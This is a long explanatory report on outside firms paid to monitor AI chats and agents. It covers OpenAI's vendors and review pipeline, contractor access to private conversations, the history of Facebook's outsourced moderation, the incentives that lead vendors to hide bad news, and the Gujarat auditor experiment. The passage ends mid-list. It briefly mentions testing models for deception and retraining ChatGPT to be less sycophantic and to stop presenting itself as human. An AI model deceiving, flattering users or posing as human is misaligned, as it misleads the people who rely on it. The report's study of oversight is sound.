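# Firms paid to monitor AI behavior: their incentives and how they can fail

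## Who is paid to watch AI conversations, and what do they see?

AI monitoring means checking what AI systems and their users say and do, to find conversations or actions that break a rule or could hurt someone. Companies that run chatbots do much of this with their own staff and software, and pay other firms to do parts of it. Businesses that use AI software and schools that give pupils online accounts also pay such firms. The industry grew out of content moderation, which is the checking of what people post on social media, and some suppliers now do both.

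A *monitoring vendor* is an outside firm that reviews or scans AI conversations, or the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as writing code or sending email with little supervision), and reports problems. The *client* is whoever pays the vendor, sometimes the company whose AI system is being monitored and sometimes another party, such as a school.

The vendor produces *flags*, which are reports that a conversation or action may break a rule or cause harm. A flag on something harmless is a *false alarm*, and something harmful that goes unflagged is a *missed case*. The difficulty of the job depends a good deal on the *base rate*, the share of all conversations or actions that are actually harmful. If ten conversations in every million contain a real plan to injure somebody, the base rate is 0.001%, and the monitor has to pick those ten out from 999,990 others. No one observes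 the base rate directly, because a person or a program has to judge which conversations are harmful, and both make mistakes.

Monitoring is continuous, while an *audit* is a periodic outside check of whether a company or vendor does what it claims or what the law requires. For example, OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, the contract under which the maker of ChatGPT handles its business customers' data, lets a customer audit or inspect OpenAI at most once a year, with minimal disruption, and only as far as needed to confirm that OpenAI treats the data as the contract provides. Where data protection law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of existing audit reports instead, and the results count as OpenAI's confidential information. A yearly inspection can establish whether a review process exists and whether the records are in order, but it will not catch a threat that someone typed last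 week. A monitor might catch the threat, but its task is limited to reviewing conversations and does not include checking whether the company acts on its flags.

### Four kinds of paid watcher

People in the industry call this work "trust and safety". *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* (Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus, 2025) traces its outside suppliers to the 2000s, when the largest online platforms moved human review from their own offices to outsourcing companies. (Lazarus works in trust and safety at Meta, so this is partly an insider's account.) Platforms could outsource only the decisions they had already reduced to written rules and fixed procedures. They outsourced review of spam and pornography early, added copyright violations and child sexual abuse material by the mid-2000s, and added terrorism and extremism by the mid-2010s.

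Around then start-ups began to sell automated classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as "threat" or "harmless". Most of the survivors became part of larger companies, because each customer wanted a classifier tuned to its own rules and few could afford one. Shulruff and colleagues explain that large language models have changed the economics, because one model can apply a new rule written in plain language without being retrained. They sort today's vendors into those that sell decisions about content, software for the people who make those decisions, or expert advice. For audits, many small and mid-sized platforms that fall under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, have gone to traditional accounting firms instead.

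For AI conversations it is more useful to sort the watchers by whom they watch and for whom.

The most familiar monitors are contract workers who read chats. In its June 2026 list of outside firms that process business customers' data, OpenAI (2026) names two large outsourcing companies, TaskUs and Accenture, as content moderators. They cover ChatGPT Business and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

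Outside firms may also run automated classifiers. The same list includes Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, as a host for web pages that customers create with ChatGPT Sites. OpenAI notes that hosting firms may run security and safety classifiers on those pages and share the results. These classifiers check the pages people make with the AI, not the chats.

A newer group of firms monitors AI agents as they work. Apollo Research, which became known for testing AI models for deceptive behavior, sells one such tool, called Watcher. Several companies monitor students' accounts for schools. One of them, the American firm Gaggle, scans the accounts and alerts staff.

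| Kind of watcher | Example | Who pays | Whom it watches | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract readers | TaskUs, Accenture | The AI company | The AI company's users, and what its models write for them | The AI company |
| Automated classifiers | Cloudflare | The AI company | Customers who publish pages made with the AI | The AI company |
| Agent monitors | Apollo Research's Watcher | The business that runs the agents | The agents and, indirectly, the staff who direct them | The same business |
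| School monitors | Gaggle | The school or district | Students | School staff |

The last column matches the payer in every row. Regulators and the public do not ordinarily get a copy. OpenAI's Korean privacy policy (OpenAI, 2026) lists "support and safety monitoring services" among the vendors that may receive personal data, and says vendors handle the data under OpenAI's instructions and only to perform their duties to OpenAI. The rows differ in who is being monitored. A school has no obvious reason to hide a pupil's distress from itself, but an AI company that pays for a review of its own product will sometimes receive unwelcome findings.

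Some vendors supply the software that reviewers work in but don't judge content themselves. OpenAI lists Cinder as its platform for content moderation. Palazzolo, in *The Software Firms OpenAI Works With; o1’s Deception*, described Cinder as a little-known start-up, founded in 2021, that had raised $14 million. Software of this type typically holds the client's rules, the reviewers' screens and the managers' dashboards, and Shulruff and colleagues warn that a client who has built its whole operation on it may find it too costly to leave. They also point out that vendors do better when the law requires platforms to detect and report more, which gives vendors a commercial interest in stricter regulation. That interest conflicts with a client's wish for a report that finds little wrong.

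### The path of one conversation

OpenAI has published enough about its monitoring process for an outsider to trace how a conversation moves through it. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT over several evenings that he wants to hurt a former colleague.

The model acts first, since OpenAI trains it to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. Separately, automated systems scan what the user writes and how the account is used. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools: classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Because a single message may look harmless, OpenAI has also worked on recognizing warning signs that build up over a long conversation or across several.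 A complaint from another person can also start the process, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

If the systems flag the man's account, a trained reviewer reads the exchange, the conversation around it, and any pattern in his behavior over time. A person reviews the case because software can flag a message without determining the intent behind it, and a novelist and a stalker may type much the same sentence. The reviewer can dismiss the case as low risk, decide that it breaks OpenAI's policies, or escalate it for closer human review. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the man's account and may ban his other accounts, though he can appeal.

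A small subset of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, get a deeper investigation. Investigators score the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. When OpenAI concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. It keeps the criteria flexible, reasoning that someone planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, the means and the date. A separate process covers teenagers whose parents have linked accounts. In rare cases, if the system and the reviewers detect possible acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents without showing them the conversation.

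Very few conversations are referred to law enforcement. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026), or about one for every 4.5 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* notes that the company gave no baseline for this figure. To judge whether it is too high or too low, an outsider would need to know at least how many conversations the software flagged and how many of those a person read.

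Human review is the bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to trawl through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. For twenty years, platforms have been sending outside firms the kind of work that arrives faster than staff can read it.

An outside firm may enter the path at several points, and how much OpenAI discloses about them depends on the product.

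- **Scanning.** A hosting company may run its own classifiers on pages that customers have built with ChatGPT Sites.
- **First human review, business products.** OpenAI may share samples of content with TaskUs or Accenture, but only after its own models have flagged that content. The review platform keeps the samples only for the period of review. For GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT) that stay private to a person or workspace, the customer has to start the process, for instance by reporting one.
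- **First human review, consumer chats.** OpenAI tells consumers that it may send "select portions" of their content to service providers for data annotation and safety purposes, and that authorized staff and providers may open content to investigate abuse.
- **Customer support.** TaskUs and Accenture also answer support requests from business customers, and see whatever the customer chooses to share in the course of one.

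The decision to call the police is one that OpenAI describes as its own.

For consumer chats, it is hard to tell whether reviewers work for the AI company or an outside vendor. OpenAI calls its reviewers "trained personnel" in one place and "our team" in another, and neither phrase settles how many of them work for a vendor. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the public policies and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026 and found the same problem with all five. Each provider reserves the right to have humans read conversations and promises in some form not to sell users' data. Christakis considers those promises genuine, but he finds that sharing with vendors "remains under-disclosed", so users typically cannot tell who may read their chats or under what safeguards. He recommends that each company state which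 vendors see the plain text of chats and which get only redacted or derived data. He worked from published documents and did not inspect anyone's systems, so actual practice could be better or worse than the disclosures suggest.

### What the outside readers see

The best accounts of what contractors see come from two programs in which outside workers rate a chatbot's answers so that the company can improve the model. These workers aren't monitoring for safety or looking for dangerous users, but the programs show what access to real conversations involves in practice.

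OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed the program, known internally as Project Lily, in September 2026, using leaked documents and real prompts. The documents show the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. The contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps about a person between chats. This summary sometimes reveals what the person has used the chatbot for before and where they may live, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

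OpenAI says that it tries to remove personal information before a prompt reaches a reviewer, but acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. It uses Privacy Filter, a small model that looks for eight types of private detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a standard test set, the publicly released version caught about 98% of such details. At that rate, about 20,000 of every million personal details in prompts would still reach reviewers. The real figure for Project Lily could be higher or lower, since OpenAI uses a specially tuned version internally and real chats are messier than test sets. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, does worse when there is little context, and is "not an anonymization tool".

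Even a perfect score would leave a lot of private information in the text, because none of the eight categories covers a diagnosis, an affair or a quarrel with an employer. Even with the name removed, anyone who knows the person may recognize them from a long enough conversation, and what a stranger reads is just as intimate.

Someone who works with the prompts told Cox they did not think users knew that humans might read their chats. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users this. OpenAI did not answer before the story ran, but later pointed to a help page. Other companies do slightly better. Anthropic, which makes Claude, confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models, and says it does so for users who turn the setting on and after removing account identifiers. Of Christakis's five services, only Google's Gemini warned users in the interface not to enter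 anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Constantin argues that European law leaves little room for vagueness. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the company that collects people's data must inform them before any transfer, whether or not the recipient could identify them. On this interpretation, an AI company that outsources the review must still tell its users about it.

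The second program is Meta's. In August 2025, Business Insider spoke to four contract workers who had reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot, hired through Alignerr and Outlier, two companies that recruit people to train AI. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that the workers had read chats containing real names, phone numbers and email addresses. The users in these chats talked to the AI as they would to a friend or romantic partner, and sometimes sent it explicit photos. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that two of the four had seen selfies. Four workers are too few to show how often this happens on a service that then had a billion monthly users. But they had done similar projects for other Silicon Valley clients, and they said unredacted personal data was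 more common on Meta's.

Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data, intentionally limits what contractors see, and tells them how to handle any personal information they come across. It also said that contractors on personalization projects may see certain personal information as part of their work, which means that the access was deliberate on those projects at least.

Paid review of AI conversations predates chatbots. Smith recalls reports from 2019 that contractors for Apple regularly heard extremely sensitive recordings from its voice assistant Siri, and that Amazon had thousands of employees and contractors reviewing clips from Alexa.

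Safety reviewers have much the same kind of access as the quality raters in the two programs, but the material they see is probably worse. A quality rater gets a broad range of ordinary chats, while a moderator at TaskUs or Accenture gets samples that a classifier has flagged as likely violations. Redaction also interferes more with safety work. A rater can judge whether a reply is sycophantic without knowing who received it, but a reviewer deciding whether a threat is credible may need the intended victim's name, the street and the date, which are among the details a privacy filter is meant to remove. A client that hires outside safety reviewers must therefore either show them more personal detail than it would like or have them judge with less than they need.

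### More readers, more places to leak from

Every firm that can read a conversation adds another way for it to leak. Shulruff and colleagues list data security and privacy among the possible drawbacks of buying moderation instead of building it. Project Lily is a small example, since real users' prompts reached a newsroom. Whoever showed them to a reporter may well have thought the public ought to know, but someone with the same access and worse motives could have taken them elsewhere.

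To reduce the risk of leaks, OpenAI shares only samples of flagged business content, binds its providers to confidentiality, and says it logs all access to user content. Sampling and short retention limit how much data any one firm can leak. Logging is weaker protection, because it mostly helps the company find out afterwards who opened a file, and it can't stop someone from photographing a screen.

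The offices are also far apart. TaskUs processes OpenAI's customer data in the Philippines, and Accenture does so in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. An older copy of Anthropic's vendor list, which ConductAtlas keeps, includes outside user-support firms in South Africa and Canada. Each site has its own staff, turnover and physical security, and users have no contract with any of these firms.

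## What happened when social media companies outsourced content moderation?

During the 2010s, the largest social media companies outsourced most of their human content review. The platform wrote the rules, the vendor hired people to apply them, and the platform graded the results. An AI company that pays contractors to read flagged chats has a similar contract, so this history is useful evidence of how the arrangement works out. Most of the evidence concerns Facebook, which was the largest platform and answered more questions than its rivals.

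Around 2009 Facebook's moderation team had a dozen employees and a one-page list of things to delete. Dave Willner, one of them, remembers the list as "things like Hitler and naked people". He later wrote the 15,000-word rulebook behind Facebook's public standards, according to *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants* (Barrett, 2020), a report for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. By 2010 users were reporting more posts than the team could read, and Facebook turned to contractors. In 2013 it had about 1,000 moderators, or one for every million users, and most were outsourced. By 2020 it had 15,000, or one for every 160,000 users, and the overwhelming majority were still outsourced. At that time, about 10,000 people moderated YouTube and other Google products, and 1,500 moderated Twitter.

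### Why the platforms hired contractors

Willner calls outsourcing "strictly a business-ops decision", based on cost and flexibility. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019), an article on the technology site The Verge, reported that the vendor Cognizant paid a moderator in Arizona $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee earned $240,000 in salary, bonuses and stock. That comparison overstates the saving, because Facebook probably wouldn't have paid moderators as much as its engineers, but it also leaves out the Facebook benefits that contractors didn't get.

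Vendors could also hire fast. After users posted videos of killings in the spring of 2017, Mark Zuckerberg promised to add 3,000 moderators to the existing 4,500. A platform that gets moderators from a vendor doesn't have to lay them off when demand falls.

Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Barrett that outsourcing is also "a way to achieve plausible deniability". That motive is hard to prove, but Barrett saw the effect when he asked about a form in which Accenture, another vendor, warned moderators that the job could damage their mental health. Arun Chandra, a Facebook vice president, said he didn't think he could comment on what Accenture was doing, and YouTube said Accenture was best placed to answer. CPL Resources, which ran moderation for Facebook in Dublin, would not discuss work for specific clients.

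Chandra gave a more ordinary reason for outsourcing moderation. He said big companies often contract out work outside their core expertise, and most of the Fortune 500 do so with their finance back offices. Barrett replies that moderation is core to a social network because users and advertisers would leave without it.

### What the vendors could not do

More than 100 people at Facebook worked on the rules. Monika Bickert, who led them, said the rules were so detailed in order to leave moderators as little discretion as possible. Official changes usually came every other Wednesday, and further guidance came almost daily.

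The vendor's staff had to apply these rules even when they thought them wrong. A Phoenix moderator left up the sentence "Autistic people should be sterilized" because Facebook did not count autism as a protected characteristic, though he would have had to remove the same sentence about men. Every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. Team leaders therefore filled gaps in the rules themselves. When the standards did not explicitly cover erotic asphyxiation, one leader allowed pictures of choking unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Moderators read hundreds of posts a day and were well placed to notice where the rules failed, but Cognizant had a commercial reason not to report those failures to Facebook.

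Moderators also saw only part of what a user did. In Phoenix, posts arrived in no particular order, and a moderator might judge 400 a day at under 30 seconds each. *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), notes that an off-site vendor may be able to judge a reported message but lack the access needed to investigate the inbox and behavior of a suspected child sex offender. Platforms often reserve such investigations for their own employees. This protects users' privacy, but the vendor can miss an offender even if it judges every message it sees correctly.

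The moderators also could not speak publicly. Cognizant's staff in Phoenix signed agreements not to discuss their work or acknowledge that Facebook was the client. In Tampa the agreements ran to 14 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Report reveals desperate working conditions of Facebook moderators*. The companies had real reasons for secrecy, since angry users might come looking for the person who deleted their posts, and moderators handled private data. But moderators told Newton that the agreements also shielded both companies from criticism of working conditions. A narrower agreement could have protected users' names while letting moderators describe their workload.

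### Inside Cognizant's sites

Cognizant, an American business services company with about 290,000 employees at the time, had a two-year contract with Facebook worth $200 million. CRN's *Cognizant Getting $200M From Facebook To Moderate Violent Content* attributes that figure to a former employee who spoke to The Verge. Cognizant does not publish what it earned from moderation. About 1,000 people moderated Facebook in Phoenix, and 800 did so in Tampa, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. If the contract covered only these two sites, moderators' basic pay would have taken a little over half of the $100 million a year, leaving the rest for supervisors, offices, counselors and profit.

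Moderators earned $15 an hour, well above the legal minimum in either state and more than most local call centers paid. Their complaints were about the job itself. They got two 15-minute breaks, half an hour for lunch, and nine minutes of "wellness time" for when the material became too much. They had to log every time they left their desks, and lines for the few toilets could use up most of a break. Facebook graded their work by what it called accuracy, the share of sampled decisions that its own checkers agreed with, and a moderator could be fired over a handful of errors a week. One of Cognizant's internal checkers began carrying a gun to work because moderators he had marked down threatened to beat him up in the parking lot.

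Some of what Newton heard bears on the quality of the monitoring. One former moderator said he had used marijuana on the job almost daily. Six said that conspiracy theories were often well received on the work floor, and after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, some moderators came to believe the posts they were reviewing. The checker with the gun had watched so many videos about September 11, 2001, that he no longer thought the attacks were terrorism. No one measured how often this happened or how many decisions it changed. Still, a client that measures whether decisions agree with its rules might not notice that some reviewers had begun to share the views they were reviewing.

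Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees. Most were unhappy, and all but the executives appeared under false names. Facebook said their stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience and let him visit the site. There, with their boss sitting beside them, five volunteers told him that they felt safe and supported and that most of the content was mild. Neither group is a fair sample of a thousand people, but both accounts can be true, since most posts can be dull and the few terrible ones can still harm the people who review them.

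In June 2019 The Verge published a second investigation, about Cognizant's Tampa site. Workers described fistfights, thefts and a filthy office. A moderator named Keith Utley, a 42-year-old former Coast Guard officer, had collapsed at work and died of an apparent heart attack. Colleagues said he had been under extreme stress, though this does not establish that the job killed him. Cognizant told CRN that it worked hard to keep the site safe and clean, and that like any large employer it routinely dealt with personnel problems. Facebook promised moderators a raise of three dollars an hour and better psychological screening.

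Four months later Cognizant left the business. The Verge's *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations* (2019) quotes the company's statement that some of its content work was "not in line with our strategic vision". The statement did not mention the press coverage. Moderation employed thousands of people at Cognizant but was a small part of the company, so the bad publicity may well have cost more than the contract was worth. Facebook said it would make up for the lost capacity by expanding operations that another company ran in Texas, but the Cognizant moderators' experience with the rules did not automatically move with the contract.

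### Accenture's warning and the moderators' settlement

Accenture, which had more than 500,000 employees, moderated Facebook from Austin, Texas, and other places. In February 2019 Bloomberg News reported that many moderators in Austin tried to give the work as little attention as possible, listening to music or streaming films while they reviewed content. Accenture did not address that account when Barrett asked about it.

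The following winter, Accenture told moderators at Facebook and YouTube sites in Europe and the United States to sign the form that Facebook would not discuss, a two-page statement that the content could affect their mental health and even lead to post-traumatic stress disorder. The form also included a notice that the company's "wellness coach" was not a doctor and could not diagnose or treat anyone. Accenture said that it regularly updated the information it gave staff, offered an "industry-leading" wellness program, and imposed no consequences on people who did not sign. Although the form included a warning about the risk, it left workers with much of the responsibility for managing it.

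Former moderators sued Facebook in California in 2018, saying that constant exposure to disturbing material had injured them. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators in the United States, so an even split would have given each less than $5,200 before lawyers' fees. Each could receive $1,000 for medical screening, and those with evidence of serious harm up to $50,000. Facebook also agreed to make its vendors give moderators more access to licensed counselors.

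So the client still paid for the moderators' injuries despite outsourcing their work, while the vendors controlled working conditions. The Intercept (2020) reported in June that Accenture had added 48 minutes to the shifts of many North American moderators shortly after the settlement. By October, during the coronavirus pandemic, Accenture was sending moderators back to offices and declining to answer their questions about hazard pay (The Intercept, 2020).

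In 2019, Facebook began commissioning independent audits to check whether vendors met its standards for looking after moderators. Chandra declined to discuss the early results, so outsiders could not tell whether conditions had improved.

### Should the platforms have kept the work?

Barrett's report is the fullest argument for ending outsourcing. He interviewed executives at Facebook, Google and Twitter, academics, activists, and former moderators. All three companies refused to let him visit a moderation site, so he could not speak to current reviewers there. Of the five former contract moderators he quotes by name, two were suing over the work and two more were considering it. These four had a stake in how the work was portrayed, though that does not make their accounts false. Barrett later filed an affidavit at the request of the lawyers suing Facebook in Kenya.

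He blames outsourcing for poor care of moderators, chaotic workplaces that led to bad decisions, and neglect of countries far from Silicon Valley. He recommends hiring moderators as employees, doubling their number to 30,000, and putting a senior executive in charge of them.

Barrett accepts that employees would also suffer from watching murders, but he makes a fairly strong case that contractors got worse mental health care. Facebook offered staff at its headquarters free individual therapy and psychiatry, while a moderator in Dublin remembers yoga, breathing exercises and finger painting.

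It is harder to show that outsourcing caused bad decisions. Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that moderators got more than one case in ten wrong, which would mean 300,000 mistakes a day if they reviewed three million posts. But Facebook had no comparable workforce of employees to measure that error rate against. The closest comparison comes from Valera Zaicev, who reviewed Russian-language content in Dublin. In his first year he worked in Facebook's own building, handled 60 to 80 cases a day, and could ask Facebook employees who knew the region. CPL then ran the work from a building two miles away, where his target rose to 350 cases a day and his supervisors "didn't know the slurs". He says his decisions got worse. But he was a contractor in both buildings. His account suggests that time and access to experts matter a great deal, and a client could require both in a contract with a vendor.

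The worst failure in Barrett's report took place in Myanmar. United Nations investigators found that Facebook had played a "determining role" in the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. During the violence, Facebook had no more than a few Burmese-speaking moderators, all of them outsourced and none in the country. It later arranged for more than 100. This looks more like Facebook's failure than its vendors', because Facebook had not ordered enough moderation. A monitoring vendor covers what its client pays it to cover, and a company can neglect a country just as easily when its moderators are employees.

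Facebook defended outsourcing by pointing out that its moderators together understood more than 50 languages and that vendors in different time zones reviewed content around the clock. When unrest in Hong Kong and Iran brought a rush of reports, vendors could also move moderators to those topics. TSPA makes a similar case for giving vendors high-volume work under settled policies. It suggests that contractors on the platform's own premises handle new and changing policies, and that employees handle dangerous investigations.

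Barrett answers that employees can also live in Manila or Dublin, and that Facebook could afford them. Rough arithmetic supports the second claim. Even at the $240,000 median, 15,000 moderators would have cost $3.6 billion a year, about a fifth of Facebook's 2019 profit. The real cost would have been far lower, because moderators would have earned less and Facebook would have stopped paying the vendors. Surges in work are a better argument for outsourcing, since an employer that hires enough staff for the busiest week has idle staff in all the others. The larger workforce Barrett proposes would provide some slack, but Facebook would have to pay for it all year.

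Vendors can also lose capacity when a client most needs it. In March 2020 the pandemic emptied the moderation offices. The platforms feared leaks if contractors worked from home, so they relied more heavily on software, which they admitted would remove too much. Facebook's system flagged posts by volunteers who were making masks for doctors and nurses. Zuckerberg turned to full-time employees to handle content involving suicide, child exploitation and terrorist propaganda. This is better evidence for using both employees and vendors than for Barrett's inference that employees could do the whole job, since those categories were a small part of the content to be reviewed and the measure was temporary.

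### What insiders said about the platforms' side of the contract

The moderators' accounts contain little about how the clients behaved. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) is more useful for that. Lindsay Blackwell, a researcher who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, ran six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 practitioners from technology companies, universities and civil society. Each group listed the obstacles to moderating well at scale, mapped how a case moves through the system, redrew the map as if there were no obstacles, and then planned steps toward it. Blackwell coded the transcripts for common themes.

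Participants agreed that good moderation involves stating principles, applying them consistently, considering context and explaining decisions. They largely blamed business incentives for moderation's failures. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that anything Facebook introduced to reduce harm also reduced engagement, the measure of user activity that everyone at the company was trying to raise. She also said that working with the outsourcing sites was slow and grueling and that performance reviews rewarded new features instead, so employees stopped doing it. If she is right, contractors lacked guidance partly because the client's employees could not advance their careers by providing it.

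Money alone might not have solved this. Matthew Katsaros, who had worked at both companies, pointed out that Facebook had spent billions and employed tens of thousands of people without any clear sign that the problem had shrunk. Others stressed that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and that more spending would not resolve that. One participant recalled a hurricane in the Philippines that cut the power, so none of the reviewers there could work.

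The study has clear limits, most of which Blackwell states. She recruited partly from people she already knew, and the participants were mostly Western, white and highly educated. Nine had been moderators, as volunteers or for pay, but the low-paid contract workers who did the outsourced work were largely missing. Eleven of the 17 anonymous participants were current employees of major technology companies, which suggests that people inside the client firms also felt unable to speak freely. The study is also not wholly independent of Barrett's, because Roberts and Del Harvey, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, were sources for both. The workshops recorded what experienced people believe went wrong, so they cannot measure how much of the harm came from outsourcing.

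### Cuts, automation and the move into AI

The industry did not take Barrett's advice to bring content moderation in-house. In 2023 Sama, Facebook's contractor in Africa, quit moderation and blamed the "current economic climate". At the time, it was a co-defendant in the Kenyan lawsuit moderators had brought over their working conditions. Barrett notes in *It's Past Time to Take Social Media Content Moderation In-House* that Facebook's parent company, Meta, reportedly moved the work to a similar firm.

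Twitter chose to do less moderation after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. He cut nearly a third of the trust and safety staff and reportedly made deep cuts to the contract workforce. Blackwell cites research that found the average share of hate speech on the platform quadrupled within weeks. Musk also reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts, so the increase cannot be attributed to the moderation cuts alone.

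Meta announced in January 2025 that it would greatly reduce automated detection and end its fact-checking program. Fact-checkers had worked under a different kind of contract from moderators. Meta paid news organizations to judge whether posts were true, but the organizations chose which posts to check, reached their own verdicts, and published articles explaining them. The head of one, PolitiFact, told Barrett that Facebook had no say in its ratings. Fact-checkers therefore had much of the freedom that moderators lacked, but Meta could still end the program at will.

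Software now does much of the routine work. According to an analysis of a European Union database cited in PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026), automated systems made 97% of detections of potentially violating content on major platforms, and more than half of all removal decisions involved no human. PwC expects vendors to move from high-volume review to testing AI systems and handling difficult cases. PwC sells advice to companies making that change, so it has a financial interest in promoting this forecast.

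Accenture and TaskUs, both long-standing social media moderation contractors, now review flagged content for OpenAI. Willner, who wrote Facebook's rulebook, also went on to work in AI, and by 2023 he was OpenAI's head of trust and safety. The accounts of Accenture's sites date from 2019 and 2020 and concern social media. They do not show how the company treats the people who review ChatGPT content today, but they give a client reason to ask.

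### What carries over to AI monitoring

OpenAI divides the work with its contractors in almost the same way that social media companies did. It writes the usage rules, decides what the contractors see, and receives their findings. The contractors for its business products see only what its models have already flagged, so they can catch false alarms but not missed cases. Facebook's moderators also received reports from users about posts that the software had missed.

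Most chatbot conversations have no second user to complain, which also makes it much harder for outsiders to check the reviewers' work. The advocacy group Avaaz searched Facebook for hate speech against Bengali Muslims in the Indian state of Assam and reported 213 of the clearest examples, but Facebook removed only 96. The news organization ProPublica asked Facebook to explain 49 decisions that readers had questioned, and Facebook admitted error in 22. Neither sample was representative, but both revealed mistakes that Facebook would not have announced. Outsiders could collect these cases because other people had seen the posts. They cannot search other people's conversations with a chatbot, so much of what the public learns will have to come from the reviewers, and broad confidentiality agreements would do more damage than they did at Facebook.

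Other parts of this history apply less well to AI monitoring. A firm that monitors AI agents with software does not need human reviewers to work night shifts or look at traumatic material, although people who read the worst chats face much the same risk as Facebook's moderators. A wrong decision can also do more harm. Facebook could restore a wrongly deleted post, but an AI company that wrongly reports a user to the police cannot undo the police visit.

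Firms that monitor AI also review a different kind of material. Facebook's moderators judged posts written by users, but in an AI conversation the client's own product writes half the text. A reviewer who finds something harmful may therefore have found a fault in that product.

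## How does payment by the watched company change what a monitor reports?

A vendor that finds a fault in an AI company's product has to report it to the company that pays for the monitoring. This gives the vendor a *conflict of interest*, a stake in reporting something other than what it finds. Even without a bribe or an outright lie, the vendor can describe a pattern as a few isolated cases, choose milder words, or avoid looking very hard.

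### The arithmetic of bad news

Suppose a vendor has found a serious problem and cares only about money. If it reports the problem, it may lose the contract. If it hides the problem, it may lose more when someone finds out. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > added chance of losing the contract × value of the contract.

Say the contract earns the vendor $2 million a year after costs, and bad news adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the client will not renew. Reporting then has an expected cost of $400,000. If the hidden failure came out, the vendor would lose $5 million in damages, legal fees and other clients, but the chance of that is only 5%, so hiding the problem has an expected cost of $250,000. Silence saves the vendor $150,000. Changing either probability can reverse the choice:

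| Case | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-point renewal risk, 5% exposure | $400,000 | $250,000 | Hide |
| Exposure rises to 10% | $400,000 | $500,000 | Report |
| Renewal risk falls to 5 points | $100,000 | $250,000 | Report |

With a 20-point renewal risk, the vendor breaks even at an 8% chance of exposure. These figures are invented and count only one year of the contract. A vendor that expected to keep the client for three years would have $6 million at stake, and honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 24%.

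Real vendors also employ people who would report the problem regardless of the consequences. But the person who decides how to word a finding may be an account manager who will lose this year's bonus if the client leaves and may have changed jobs by the time the problem becomes public.

Whether bad news puts a vendor's renewal at risk depends on what the client wants to know. An AI company that is trying to catch violent users has good reason to want accurate flags, and might drop a vendor that missed too many of them. Bad news is riskier for the vendor when it concerns the company's own model, when a regulator or a court could obtain the report, or when the manager who receives it is responsible for the fault.

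### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment by the watched company changes a monitor's reports comes from pollution auditing in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the state's environmental regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to both the plant and the regulator.

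The rules already contained safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for filing false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

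The sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment group they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
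- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These visits were *back-checks*, meaning second, independent reviews of cases that a monitor has already judged.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

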